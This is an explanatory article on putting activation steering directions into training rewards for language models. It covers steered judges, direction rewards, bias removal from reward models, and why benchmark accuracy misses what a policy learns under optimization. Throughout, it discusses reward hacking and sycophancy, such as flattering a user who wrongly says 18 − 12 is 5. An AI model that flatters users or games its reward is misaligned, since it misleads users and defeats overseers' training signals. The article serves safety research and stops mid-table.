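# Using steering directions in the reward: what happens when a policy is optimized against them

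## What does it mean to put a steering direction into a reward?

A steering direction is a vector, a list of numbers, that changes a language model's behavior when added to or removed from the model's internal state. Researchers have found directions for refusal, flattery, agreement with mistaken users and many other traits. They first used them to study models and to adjust a finished model's behavior during use. Some now build them into training rewards, the scores that determine which responses a learning algorithm makes more likely. A direction can alter the model that does the scoring, measure a response, or steer the model being trained as it writes. These procedures fail in different ways, and the literature describes them in overlapping terms.

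### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries a vector for each token through a stack of layers. In a small model the vector has one or two thousand entries. Each layer reads the vector, works out an update and adds the update back on. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, write the two halves of a layer as

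h′ = h + Attn(LN(h))

h_next = h′ + MLP(LN(h′))

where LN rescales the vector, Attn (attention) brings in information from earlier tokens, and MLP is a small feed-forward network. The vector's value at one layer for one token is an *activation*. Since every layer adds to what came before, a change made halfway up the stack reaches all the later layers and, through them, the next word.

Activation steering means deliberately changing a model's activations while it runs. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) compare it with older ways of adapting a model. Fine-tuning changes the weights and prompting changes the input, whereas steering changes the activations, and its effect ends when the intervention ends. The method relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models encode concepts such as sentiment or truthfulness as directions in activation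 space. Ostermann and colleagues need this hypothesis to hold only well enough for an intervention to have a predictable effect, and they do not claim that it holds for every concept, layer or model.

The usual recipe for finding a direction is subtraction. Collect texts that show a behavior and texts that do not, run the model on both sets, record the activations at one layer, and take the difference of the averages:

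v = (mean activation with the behavior) − (mean activation without it)

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) used a single pair of prompts, such as "love" and "hate". *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) used hundreds of pairs. The two prompts in each pair contain the same multiple-choice question but end with opposite answer letters. Most of the question's effect on the activations therefore cancels in the subtraction, and averaging over many questions reduces the influence of anything specific to one of them.

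Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of the truth, is the trait that researchers in this area have steered most often. Vennemeyer and colleagues give an example in which a user writes that 18 − 12 is 5 and asks what the model thinks. The model replies, "You are brilliant. I think 18-12 = 5." They kept only questions that the model answers correctly when nobody suggests an answer, so ignorance does not explain the mistake.

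That reply contains both flattery and false agreement, and each has its own direction. In Qwen3-30B-Instruct, an open-weight model, the cosine similarity (1 for parallel vectors, 0 for perpendicular ones) between the directions for sycophantic agreement and genuine agreement, where the user is right, falls from about 0.99 in the early layers to about 0.07 by layer 25. The praise direction stays nearly perpendicular to both throughout. Adding the sycophantic-agreement direction changed the rate of that behavior by 16.6 percentage points, averaged over layers, while the largest side effect on the other two behaviors averaged 1 point. "The sycophancy direction" is therefore shorthand for separate directions, and treating them as one in a reward is risky. Training against praise alone might remove "You are brilliant" but leave the model agreeing that 18 − 12 = 5.

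Subtraction also returns a vector whether or not the model encodes the behavior. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) looked for a direction that would predict whether a model was about to drop a correct answer because the user objected. They measured it by AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. In an early sample of 52 episodes from Qwen2.5-1.5B, the direction scored 0.81 on the same examples used to compute it. With 1,536 entries and 52 examples, a difference of means can separate almost any labeling, including a meaningless one. On held-out questions, with much more data, the best result was 0.58 for Qwen and 0.55 for a second model, Llama-3.2-1B, both below the 0.70 threshold set in advance. The same procedure scored 1.000 on an easier question, whether the prompt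 contained an objection at all, so the method can find a direction where there is one.

Vennemeyer and colleagues, by contrast, separated sycophantic from genuine agreement with an AUROC above 0.97 in the middle layers. Their model was about twenty times larger, and they read the activation at the end of a finished sentence, whereas Aamir and Bin Adil read it before the model began its second answer. A scorer also reads finished text, so it is closer to Vennemeyer and colleagues' setup. It would still be rash to reward a model for moving along a direction that nobody has checked on held-out examples.

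### Three ways to steer

Suppose an activation had only two entries, h = (3, 4), and the direction were v = (1, 0), which has length one.

*Addition* replaces h with h + αv, where the multiplier α sets the strength. With α = 2 the activation becomes (5, 4), and with α = −2 it becomes (1, 4). Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every token after the user's prompt. With a multiplier of 2 at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B, the model called a plan to eat dessert at every meal "a great idea", and with −2 it recommended a balanced diet. Larger multipliers degraded the text, so the researchers kept to a limited range.

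*Removal* replaces h with h − (v·h)v. Here the dot product v·h is 3, so the result is (0, 4). *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) calls this operation directional ablation and lists it and addition as the two popular ways of applying a steering vector. Addition shifts every activation by the same amount, while removal subtracts however much of the direction is present, which can be a lot for one token and nothing for another.

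*Substitution* replaces the activation at a chosen place in the model with a stored one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the version common in interpretability research, where the stored activation comes from a run on a different input. The stored activation can also be an average. *Multimodal Task Vectors Enable Many-Shot Multimodal In-Context Learning* (2024) averages activations over many worked examples and inserts the means at selected attention heads, the units that compute attention in parallel within a layer. The model then benefits from the examples without having them in its prompt. Strictly speaking, this kind of substitution involves no direction, because it doesn't subtract one activation from another.

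One can also compute v·h (3 in the toy case) without changing the activation. This is a measurement, and it doesn't change the model's behavior. Much of the confusion about these rewards starts because the same v can be used for both measuring and steering.

### Rewards and the policy-gradient step

The *policy* is the model being trained. It assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. A *reward model* takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the classic pipeline in three steps. First, developers train a model to follow instructions. Second, they collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Third, they sample responses from the policy and adjust it according to the reward model's scores. When a question has a definite answer, as in arithmetic, developers can replace the reward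 model with a *verifier*, a program that checks the answer.

The adjustment works by comparison. Here are four replies a policy might give to the user who thinks 18 − 12 is 5, with invented scores from a reward model that favors warmth.

| Reply | Reward-model score | GRPO advantage | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You are brilliant. I think it is 5." | 0.9 | +1.41 | +0.40 | −1 |
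| "Good try! It is 6." | 0.7 | +0.47 | +0.13 | +1 |
| "6." | 0.4 | −0.94 | −0.27 | +1 |
| "Yes, 5." | 0.4 | −0.94 | −0.27 | −1 |

GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, computes each reply's *advantage* by subtracting the group's mean score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. As *OR Else* (2026) puts the rule, a positive advantage marks a response above the group mean and a negative one marks a response below it. RLOO, or REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, compares each reply with the average of the others and skips the division. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, write its update for k replies y₁ … yₖ to a prompt x as the average, over the replies, of

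(reward of yᵢ − mean reward of the other k − 1) × ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

where π(yᵢ | x) is the probability that the policy gives to that reply. A step along this gradient makes replies with positive advantages more probable and the rest less so, in proportion to the size of the advantage. GRPO usually adds a clip, which removes the incentive to push a token's probability further once it has moved a set fraction away from its value at the time of sampling.

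Adding the same amount to all four scores would leave every advantage in the table unchanged. A change to the scorer therefore affects this kind of training only if it changes the gaps between the scores of replies to the same prompt. A steered judge that lowers every score by the same amount doesn't change what the policy learns. The algorithm also uses only the value of the score and passes no gradient back through the scorer, so the policy can adapt to a steering direction inside the scorer only by trial and error, as some replies score higher than others.

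With this reward model, the flattering wrong answer gains the most. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) distinguishes the true reward, which designers want to maximize, from the *proxy reward*, the measurable score they maximize instead. *Reward hacking* means raising the proxy without achieving what it stands for. The invented scores are plausible, since Aamir and Bin Adil cite work by Sharma and colleagues in which models trained on human preferences rewarded sycophantic responses.

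The standard guard is a *KL penalty*, a charge for moving the policy's distribution away from a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before this stage of training. Ahmadian and colleagues write the penalized reward as

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

A reply that has become ten times as probable as it was under the reference model incurs a penalty of about 2.3β. The penalty is considered crucial because optimizing a reward model without it makes the text less coherent. Some later projects still omit it, including those of the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The penalty also applies at the same rate to honest improvement and to flattery.

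Designers can use a scorer without training the policy. In *best-of-n*, they sample n responses and keep the one with the highest score. With n = 4 and the reward model above, the user receives the flattering response. Best-of-n can only choose among the n responses the policy produces, whereas repeated training steps can make the policy give responses it would almost never have given at the start.

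### Where the vector enters

Steering directions can enter this loop at three places, and the wrong answer about 18 − 12 looks different from each.

In a *steered scorer*, the vector modifies activations inside the judge, which is itself a language model. The judge receives the user's message, the flattering reply and a question such as whether the reply is honest, and the score is the probability it gives to the word "Yes". If this probability is 0.6 without steering, and adding, removing or substituting activations partway through the judge's computation lowers it to 0.1, the reward is 0.1. The policy's activations are unchanged, and the policy is rewarded for text that raises the altered judge's probability of "Yes". *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) uses this design, substituting stored averages at selected attention heads, and proposes using the score for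 both best-of-n and reinforcement learning.

A *direction reward* scores a finished reply by its projection on a steering direction v, without steering any model. A model reads the reply, and the training code averages that model's activations over the reply's tokens at one layer and takes the dot product with v. A penalty on a persona vector, which is a direction for a character trait, works this way, and a reward read through a probe or a sparse-autoencoder feature is similar. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the projection on the sycophancy direction, measured in standard deviations from its average. A wrong, flattering reply 1.5 standard deviations above average earns −1.5, and a correct reply with an average projection earns 1. But a wrong reply 2 standard deviations below average earns 2, and the reward has no upper limit. The reward depends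 on how the text moves the reading model's activations, which is not the same as whether the text is sycophantic.

If the reward is computed from the activations of a frozen copy of the model as it processes the reply, the policy can raise its reward only by writing differently. If the reward uses the policy's own activations instead, training can also change the activations that the same words produce.

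With *steered rollouts*, the vector acts on the policy while it writes. *VSPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) samples a group of replies at several steering strengths, for instance −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3, along a direction for the desired behavior. One of its target behaviors is robustness to misleading context, which is what the arithmetic case calls for. Each reply earns r₀ + λα, where r₀ is the reward for correctness, α is the steering strength and λ is a weight. The bonus λα depends only on the steering strength, not on the activations or a judge's assessment of the text. The same flattering sentence would therefore earn a bonus of +0.3λ at one end of the range and −0.3λ at the other. The update is then applied to the unsteered policy, so that it learns to write without steering what it had written with steering. The policy can't increase this bonus through clever wording,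 but it can receive the bonus for a reply that steering didn't affect.

*Policy Gradient Steering* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2026) combines policy gradients and steering vectors in a way that fits none of these cases. It freezes the policy and uses rewards to construct the vector. Its test case also shows a weakness of constructing vectors by subtracting activations. In a small grid with two routes to a goal, a contrastive vector left the chance of taking the preferred upper route at 0.41, against 0.43 with no intervention, while the vector built from rewards raised it to 0.82. Both routes produce the same activation at the fork, so the difference there is zero, and any difference found later reflects the consequences of the choice. The network's activations depend only on its current position, whereas a language model's also depend on the text so far, so the failure may not be as complete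 in a language model.

Only the steered scorer literally computes a reward from steered activations. Most of the evidence on what happens to a policy under training comes from direction rewards, and it applies imperfectly to the steered scorer because a vector can be good for steering and poor for measuring. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports such a vector. As the steering strength rose from 0 to 2, sycophantic agreement fell steeply, while agreement with correct statements about hard facts stayed above 70 percent. Yet the direction projected almost equally onto the subspaces for the two kinds of agreement, with a ratio between 0.90 and 0.97, so a score read along it might well fail to distinguish them. Genadi and colleagues, whose work Aamir and Bin Adil review, found the opposite mismatch. They could detect sycophancy with linear probes on the residual stream, the running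 vector that each layer adds to, but had poor results when they steered along the same directions.

Direction rewards and steered scorers share a training loop. Each gives finished text a score, and training makes the policy more likely to produce text that scores higher than the samples it is compared with. Evidence that a policy can exploit a projection is therefore a reason to check for the same problem with a steered judge. It does not show how soon the problem would appear or what the exploiting text would look like, because that text would have to make the whole steered model answer "Yes", not just shift an average along one direction.

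## How does a steered scorer turn activations into a reward?

The most literal steered scorer starts from an ordinary chat model. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* turns such a model into a judge for a chosen criterion, using at most 130 labeled examples and without changing its weights. Other researchers start from a trained reward model and edit its activations to remove a known bias, such as a preference for long answers or for bold type and bullet points. Both methods produce a number that could be used as a reward in training, but the researchers did not train a policy on it in any of these projects. They used it to rank pairs of finished responses and, in two cases, to choose among samples from a frozen policy.

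### From labeled examples to a probability of "Yes"

Suppose a developer wants to reward honest replies to users who get their sums wrong. Each labeled example consists of a prompt, a reply and a verdict on whether the reply meets the criterion. The method writes the example out as a question to the judge, ending with "Does this response meet the specified criteria?", and runs the model up to the point where it would answer. At that last token, each attention head produces an output vector. The method records these vectors and averages them head by head:

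μ_h = (1/n) Σᵢ z_h(i)

where z_h(i) is the output of head h on example i and n is the number of examples.

A model with 7 billion parameters has several hundred attention heads, and the method steers only some of them. To choose them, it gives each head its own probability of inclusion and samples a set. It then substitutes the averages at those heads and checks how well the altered model judges labeled examples. Over 600 steps, REINFORCE, the policy-gradient algorithm that RLOO builds on, makes heads from successful sets more likely to be sampled again. The paper uses reinforcement learning only to choose heads, not to train a policy to write text.

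To score a new response r to a prompt p, the method asks the same question with the stored averages in place:

s(r | p) = P("Yes" | p, r, the question, with μ_h substituted at the selected heads)

The averages are the same for every reply. Where they replace a selected head's output, the head no longer passes on information about the particular reply, so that information has to reach the score by other routes. The head instead supplies a fixed summary of judging by this criterion. Steering can still change the score by different amounts for different replies, because the later layers combine the fixed values with the reply's own activations nonlinearly. Without this nonlinearity, steering would shift every score equally and have no effect on GRPO or RLOO.

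The judge can also compare two responses and pick the better one. Every benchmark prompt printed in the paper's appendix has this form and asks for "A" or "B". But GRPO needs one number per reply, and a judge that can pick the better of two responses may still score single responses unreliably. The published accuracies are therefore better evidence of how well the judge compares responses than of how reliable the probability of "Yes" is as a score.

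### How much of the gain comes from steering?

RewardBench is a standard collection of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open-weight model, picked the better response in 72.0 percent of pairs when prompted as a judge with no examples, and in 77.2 percent as an Activation Reward Model (Activation RM). With only twelve labeled examples, the Activation RM scored 76.1 percent, while fine-tuning a small set of added weights on 130 examples gave 73.6 percent. On the "Chat Hard" pairs, however, the Activation RM did slightly worse than the prompted judge (57.1 versus 58.6 percent). GPT-4o, a much larger model, scored 87.6 percent overall without steering.

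The gains are uneven across criteria too. On a multimodal version of the benchmark, LLaVA-OneVision-7B's overall score rose from 48.0 to 53.8 percent. Its safety score rose from 4.9 to 81.6, while its score for general correctness fell from 53.5 to 49.9, which is chance level. The paper's explanation is that a few examples can define a narrow criterion such as safety but not a broad one such as mathematics, where the next problem may come from a different branch of the subject. If so, steered scorers suit rewards for one well-defined trait better than rewards for overall quality.

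The same paper introduces PreferenceHack, a benchmark of pairs in which the worse response has a feature that judges are known to overrate. It has three text-only splits and three with images, each with 80 examples for steering and 920 for testing. In the length split, the better response is a short human-written summary of a Reddit post, and the worse one is a summary that GPT-4o-mini was told to pad with repetition. In the format split, the worse response is a rejected answer rewritten as an unhelpful list. In the positivity split, it is a good answer rewritten as cheerful flattery without useful information. The table gives the percentage of text-only pairs in which each scorer preferred the better response, where guessing would give 50%.

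| Model and scorer | Length | Format | Positivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, prompted judge | 1.4 | 41.6 | 88.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, judge with 8 examples in the prompt | 8.7 | 47.4 | 87.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Sparse Attention Vectors | 73.5 | 65.8 | 93.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Activation RM | 78.4 | 68.3 | 96.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, prompted judge | 14.5 | 44.9 | 59.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, Sparse Attention Vectors | 45.8 | 75.3 | 86.5 |
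| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, Activation RM | 49.2 | 79.9 | 90.1 |

The prompted Qwen judge chose the padded summary almost every time, even though it was instructed not to let length bias its verdict. Steering raised its score by 77 points. The same procedure raised the LLaVA-OneVision judge's score only to chance level.

The most important comparison is with Sparse Attention Vectors, which also uses labeled examples to extract features from attention heads but classifies responses directly from those features, without steering. It reaches 73.5 percent on Qwen's length split, so a classifier without steering obtains 72 of the 77 points. Activation RM leads it by 2.5 to 5.6 points across all six splits and both models. With 920 pairs, the sampling error on a single figure is around 1.5 points, so some of the individual leads could be noise, but a lead in all twelve comparisons probably isn't. Steering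 does help a good deal against the weaker baseline of reading token probabilities from the unsteered Qwen model, which gave 17.7 percent on the length split and 50.1 on RewardBench. The labeled examples and the activations therefore seem to account for most of the accuracy, and steering adds a few points to what a classifier could already extract from them.

It is also unclear what the scorer learns from the length split. The worse response is the padded one in both the steering examples and the test pairs, so a judge that had only learned to prefer shorter text would score close to 100 percent. A policy trained against that judge would be rewarded for answering in as few words as possible. The bad responses in PreferenceHack come from a language model instructed to write them, not from a policy hacking its reward, and the scorer was given 80 examples of the trick in advance.

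*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* reports no best-of-n run and no policy trained against the steered judge. The abstract of the ACL 2026 version adds claims of robustness to noisy examples and spurious reward signals. It presents the method as an alternative to the reward models used in reinforcement learning, but the results it lists are still benchmark scores.

JUSSA (Judge Using Safety-Steered Alternatives) steers the model being evaluated rather than the judge. The model answers a prompt normally, then answers it again while steered toward honesty. The judge reads the steered answer when assessing the original. For the user who thinks 18 − 12 is 5, an honest "It is 6" makes a flattering reply easier to spot. JUSSA is a tool for detecting dishonest replies, not a training method. If it were used in a reward, steering would affect the score only through the steered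 answer, and the judge would compare the policy's answer with it.

### Taking a bias out of a finished reward model

A conventional reward model outputs a single number instead of answering "Yes". To build one, developers replace the part of a language model that predicts the next word with a small *reward head*, which converts the final activation into that number. Training on human preferences then teaches the model to score responses well, but also teaches it any habits in those preferences. Steering can correct such a habit without retraining.

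Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, went after formatting. Their tool is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of many features, only a few of which are active at once, and then rebuilds the activation from them. Many of the features correspond to something recognizable. The researchers had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 pairs of answers with the same wording, one in Markdown and one in plain text. For each feature they measured how much more active it was on the Markdown version, and ranked the features by

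score = (average difference) / (variance of the difference + ε)

after rescaling both quantities to run from 0 to 1. The constant ε prevents division by zero. The ranking favors features that respond to formatting strongly and in nearly every pair. They kept the top ten from the first ten layers. One of them fires on the double asterisks that mark bold type. When the reward model scores a response, the method computes the features, sets these ten to zero, rebuilds the activation and lets the model carry on from there.

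The test was RM-Bench, where each correct and each incorrect answer comes in several styles. The incorrect answer has the better formatting in the hard split, the correct answer does in the easy split, and the two match in the normal split. Averaged over six reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose by 7.3 points on the hard split but fell by 5.1 on the easy split and 1.0 on the normal split. The loss on easy pairs is expected, since better formatting went with the correct answer there. The average gain over all three splits is under half a point. Suppression also left some of the bias in place. The Tulu 3 reward model's accuracy on hard pairs rose from 33.9 to 44.2 percent, which is still worse than guessing.

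Sun and colleagues compared this with plain subtraction. At each target layer, they took the average difference between Markdown and plain-text activations and subtracted it from every activation. The percentages correct for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B were as follows.

| Scorer | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 88.9 | 74.9 | 47.3 |
| Subtraction of the average difference | 20.8 | 54.0 | 81.5 |
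| SAE features set to zero | 83.9 | 74.1 | 56.5 |

Subtracting the difference vector reversed the bias. The model now favored plain text so strongly that it got four out of five easy pairs wrong, and it could barely tell good answers from bad on matched pairs. The paper attributes this to entanglement, meaning that the vector contains information about quality as well as format, and concludes that this kind of correction requires sparse features. That conclusion seems too strong. Each layer adds to the activation it receives, so the difference measured at layer 5 already includes much of the difference from layers 1 to 4. Subtracting the difference at every layer therefore removes the same thing several times, even from responses that had no formatting.

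### Removing one direction before the reward head

A gentler intervention works without an SAE, at least for some biases. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) computed the difference in mean activation between responses with and without a bias, then removed that direction from the last activation before the reward head. They call this null-space projection, and it replaces the activation h with h − (v·h)v, where v is the bias direction.

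A small example shows why removal and subtraction behave differently at this point in the model. With h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0) again, and a linear reward head with weights w = (0.5, 1), the score is w·h = 0.5 × 3 + 4 = 5.5. A second response with activation (1, 5) also scores 5.5. Removing v leaves (0, 4) and (0, 5), which score 4 and 5, so the second response now ranks higher. Subtracting a fixed vector such as (2, 0) from both activations lowers both scores by 1, so they stay tied.

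Removing a unit direction v from the activations just before a linear head has the same effect as changing the head's weights from w to w − (w·v)v. The steered scorer is then a reward model with slightly different weights. It is still a fixed function from text to numbers, and training a policy against it could find its errors, as with any reward model.

The method worked well on length bias. Fein and colleagues took correct solutions to school mathematics problems and had a language model rewrite them at nearly three times the length. A reward model from the Allen Institute for AI preferred the correct solution to an incorrect one in 81.2 percent of cases when the correct one was concise, but in only 56.2 percent when it was verbose. Its developers had trained it on data chosen to discourage padding, and it had apparently learned to penalize length instead. Removing the length direction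 raised its accuracy to 81.9 percent on concise solutions and 75.5 percent on verbose ones. An older model based on DeBERTa favored length. It picked 83.7 percent of the verbose correct solutions and 49.5 percent of the concise ones. Removal brought both down to about 46 percent, which showed that its higher accuracy on verbose solutions had come from their length.

Hedging gave a similar result. Opening a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" lowered the five reward models' accuracy by 9 to 31 points. After removal, the effect ranged from a 3.6-point gain to a 1.8-point loss. Removing the length, position and hedging directions together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench2, a broad benchmark, only slightly, from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. The researchers had decided to accept any loss under 5 points. That standard is loose, because about 5 points separate the first and fifth models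 on the benchmark's leaderboard.

Sycophancy was hard to remove. The direction came from responses that agreed or disagreed with an answer the user had suggested. Removing it from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B made the model accept wrong suggestions less often on one set of questions (16.0 percent, down from 36.5), but correct suggestions also fixed its mistakes less often (16.8 percent, down from 57.0). Removing the direction from the Allen Institute's model made both rates worse on multiple-choice mathematics, where acceptance of wrong suggestions rose from 75.6 to 88.7 percent and useful corrections fell from 96.3 to 27.6 percent.

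Fein and colleagues attribute the failure to the way reward models represent agreement. A linear classifier reading the final layer could hardly distinguish agreement with a wrong user from agreement with a right one, with AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.77. Vennemeyer and colleagues had cleanly separated nearly the same two behaviors, but in the middle layers of a much larger chat model. These reward models may never encode the difference clearly, or they may encode it in the middle layers and lose it by the last one. In the second case, intervening at an earlier layer might work. A single direction also failed to capture another bias, toward text in the style of particular language models.

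Even where removal works, its strength needs tuning. One test measured whether reward models prefer high stated confidence only when an answer is correct. Fully removing the confidence directions raised the correlation between confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for the Skywork Qwen3-8B model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the Llama-based Skywork model. In the Llama-based model, the directions evidently carried some useful information, and removing them at half strength left the correlation unchanged.

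### Letting the steered scorer choose

Two of these projects went beyond fixed pairs and used an edited scorer to select from a policy's own output. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) studied *process reward models*, which score a solution step by step as the policy writes it. One such model gave 0.973 out of 1 to a step asserting that x is at least 5 and at most −5. In *beam search*, the policy proposes several next steps, the scorer is used to keep the best few partial solutions, and the process repeats. If a bad step scores well enough to survive, every later step in that solution builds on it.

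The researchers trained SAEs on the reward model's activations over 18,000 solutions. They labeled steps that were wrong but scored highly, and looked for features whose activity differed between those steps and the rest. SteerRM would set such features to zero. Song and colleagues instead set them to each of a range of values z in turn, recorded the reward every time and took a weighted average:

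adjusted reward = Σ_z (reward with the features set to z) × P(z)

where P(z) is how often that value occurs in the data. A step receives the same treatment whether or not it triggers the features, so triggering them no longer earns anything by that route. Statisticians call this a backdoor adjustment, and use it to estimate the effect of a cause when some third factor influences both the cause and the outcome.

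With a beam of four, average accuracy over three policies and two reward models rose from 57.3 to 60.2 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 77.9 to 79.5 percent on the easier GSM8K. Accuracy rose in all twelve combinations of policy, reward model and dataset. The edits were small, lowering the score of a hacked step by about 0.04 on average, and editing randomly chosen features had almost no effect. This is better evidence than a pair test, because the adjusted scorer had to score steps that the policy proposed. But the policies were frozen, and the features came from labeled mistakes in earlier searches. A policy in training could start making mistakes that nobody has labeled.

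Fein and colleagues tested best-of-64 selection by drawing 64 responses per prompt from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and choosing the one each reward model scored highest, with and without the length direction removed. On 807 held-out mathematics questions, removing the direction raised average accuracy from 62.1 to 62.8 percent. Nearly all of that gain came from the old DeBERTa model, which improved from 32.8 to 36.4 percent, while none of the four recent models changed by more than 0.2 points. On open-ended prompts, an automatic evaluation that corrects for length favored the edited scorer's choices for four of the models, by 1.5 to 4.4 points over an even split. For the Allen Institute's model, it favored the choices made before the edit. The edit made scores within each set of 64 less correlated with length, but the selected responses were only slightly better.

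### Why accuracy on fixed pairs doesn't measure resistance to a policy

A pair test asks how often a scorer is right about responses that somebody has already collected. Training asks the scorer about whatever the policy writes next, and the policy writes more of whatever scored well before. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, describe this as a gap between the audit distribution, on which researchers measure a bias, and the distribution of responses that the optimized policy produces. With a KL penalty of weight β, the ideal outcome of training on a reward R is the policy

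π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(R(x, y) / β)

so a response gains probability exponentially in its score.

A scoring error too rare to affect a benchmark can come to dominate a trained policy. As an invented example, suppose a steered judge gives 0.5 to ordinary replies but 1.0 to any reply containing some odd phrase, and the reference policy uses that phrase once in a thousand replies. A test of 920 pairs drawn from that policy would contain about two such replies, which could change the measured accuracy by roughly 0.2 percentage points. Best-of-64 would select a reply containing the phrase for about 6 percent of prompts. With β = 0.05, the ideal policy multiplies the phrase's odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and uses it in 96 percent of its replies. Actual training only approaches that ideal, and it has to sample the phrase before it can reinforce it.

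Pair tests also don't measure the size of the gap between two scores. In one of the Skywork models that Fein and colleagues edited, removing the hedging direction shrank the average gap between good and bad responses from 20.2 to 5.2 but changed accuracy by only 0.1 points. Under the formula above, dividing every reward by four is equivalent to multiplying β by four, as Lamparth and colleagues point out for rewards in general. A policy trained using RLOO with a fixed KL penalty would therefore learn much less from the edited scorer than from the original, though the two would score almost the same on a benchmark. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which largely cancels this effect but can also magnify tiny differences. If a judge is nearly certain about four replies and gives them 0.991, 0.992, 0.993 and 0.994, their advantages run from −1.34 to +1.34, and the policy learns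 from differences that may be noise. Benchmarks seldom test such small differences, because they pair a good response with a distinctly worse one.

At least one correction has passed its audit and then failed in use. Fein and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one by Huang and colleagues, which adjusts the finished scores rather than the activations. Across all the open-ended prompts pooled together, the earlier correction cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. Best-of-n, however, compares responses to the same prompt. Within the candidate sets for the mathematics questions, the correction raised the average size of the correlation from 0.076 to 0.096 and lowered the accuracy of the selected answers from 62.1 to 61.2 percent.

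Lamparth and colleagues prove that evaluators can't determine from any score computed only on the audit distribution whether an edit removed a bias, shifted the pressure onto another bias, or overcorrected and made the policy worse, even if they know the true reward of every audited response. The result covers any edit that reduces a reward's dependence on a chosen feature, including linear-probe removal. Pair accuracy therefore can't establish whether a steered scorer will fail under training, though the result doesn't imply that it will. The researchers also reviewed 30 published methods for correcting such biases and found none reported with the evidence needed to show that the bias was gone.

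They recommend testing an edited reward with at least two reference policies, under best-of-n or actual policy optimization, and reporting changes in length, expressed confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. Among tests of steered scorers, the best-of-64 test by Fein and colleagues comes closest to this, but it used one small frozen policy and tracked only length bias.

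## What does optimization do to a steered score?

The simplest scorer is a linear reward head, which gives a response with final activation h the score w·h. Adding a direction to h just before this head has no effect on training, but removing one can change how responses rank.

### Adding a direction

If αv is added to the activation, the score becomes

w·(h + αv) = w·h + α(w·v)

The extra term is the same for every response, so it cancels out of GRPO and RLOO advantages, and best-of-n picks the same winner.

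The ideal KL-penalized policy doesn't change either. As Lamparth and colleagues note, it is unaffected by any shift in reward that depends only on the prompt, because the shift multiplies every response's weight by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are normalized. Adding an honesty vector at this point therefore trains the same policy as adding nothing, however large α is.

So an added vector matters only through the nonlinear computation after it. The mildest such nonlinearity is the readout, where a judge's probability of "Yes" is roughly a logistic function of a linear score. Three replies with linear scores of 0, 1 and 3 get probabilities of 0.50, 0.73 and 0.95. Steering that lowers each linear score by 3 changes these to 0.05, 0.12 and 0.50. The order and the best-of-n choice stay the same, but the middle reply's GRPO advantage drops from +0.02 to −0.52, so training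 now makes that reply less likely. Steering that raises each linear score by 3 puts all three probabilities between 0.95 and 1.00. The gap between top and bottom is then a tenth of its unsteered size, and the policy would learn correspondingly less under RLOO.

Many models also rescale the final activation to a standard length before reading it. If v has length one and α is very large, the score after rescaling is approximately

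w·v + (1/α) × [w·h − (w·v)(v·h)]

up to a fixed factor. The term in square brackets is the score that the response would get with v removed. Very strong addition followed by rescaling therefore ranks responses as removal does, with tiny gaps that GRPO's division by the standard deviation blows up again.

When the vector is added at an earlier layer, attention and MLP layers process the shifted activation, so a developer can no longer predict the result with algebra. A developer can check with little compute whether steering affects training by scoring the same groups of replies with and without it and comparing the advantages.

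### Removing a direction

Removal, for a direction of length one, gives

w·(h − (v·h)v) = w·h − (w·v)(v·h)

Here the subtracted term differs from reply to reply. If the policy rewrites a reply so that its activation moves along v by any amount, the score does not change. Replacing the component along v with a stored average affects rankings in the same way as removing it, since the replacement only adds a constant to what removal leaves. Replacing the entire activation at this last point would give every reply the same score. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) shows that a group of replies with identical scores contributes nothing to the gradient.

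Suppose the activation has three entries, for quality, length and formatting, and the reward head weights them by 1, 0.8 and 0.5, although the designers care only about quality. Response A is good, B is padded and C is heavily formatted. The scores in the table are calculated rather than measured.

| Response | Quality, length, format | Unsteered score | 2 units of length added | Length removed |
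|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 1, 1 | 4.3 | 5.9 | 3.5 |
| B | 2, 4, 1 | 5.7 | 7.3 | 2.5 |
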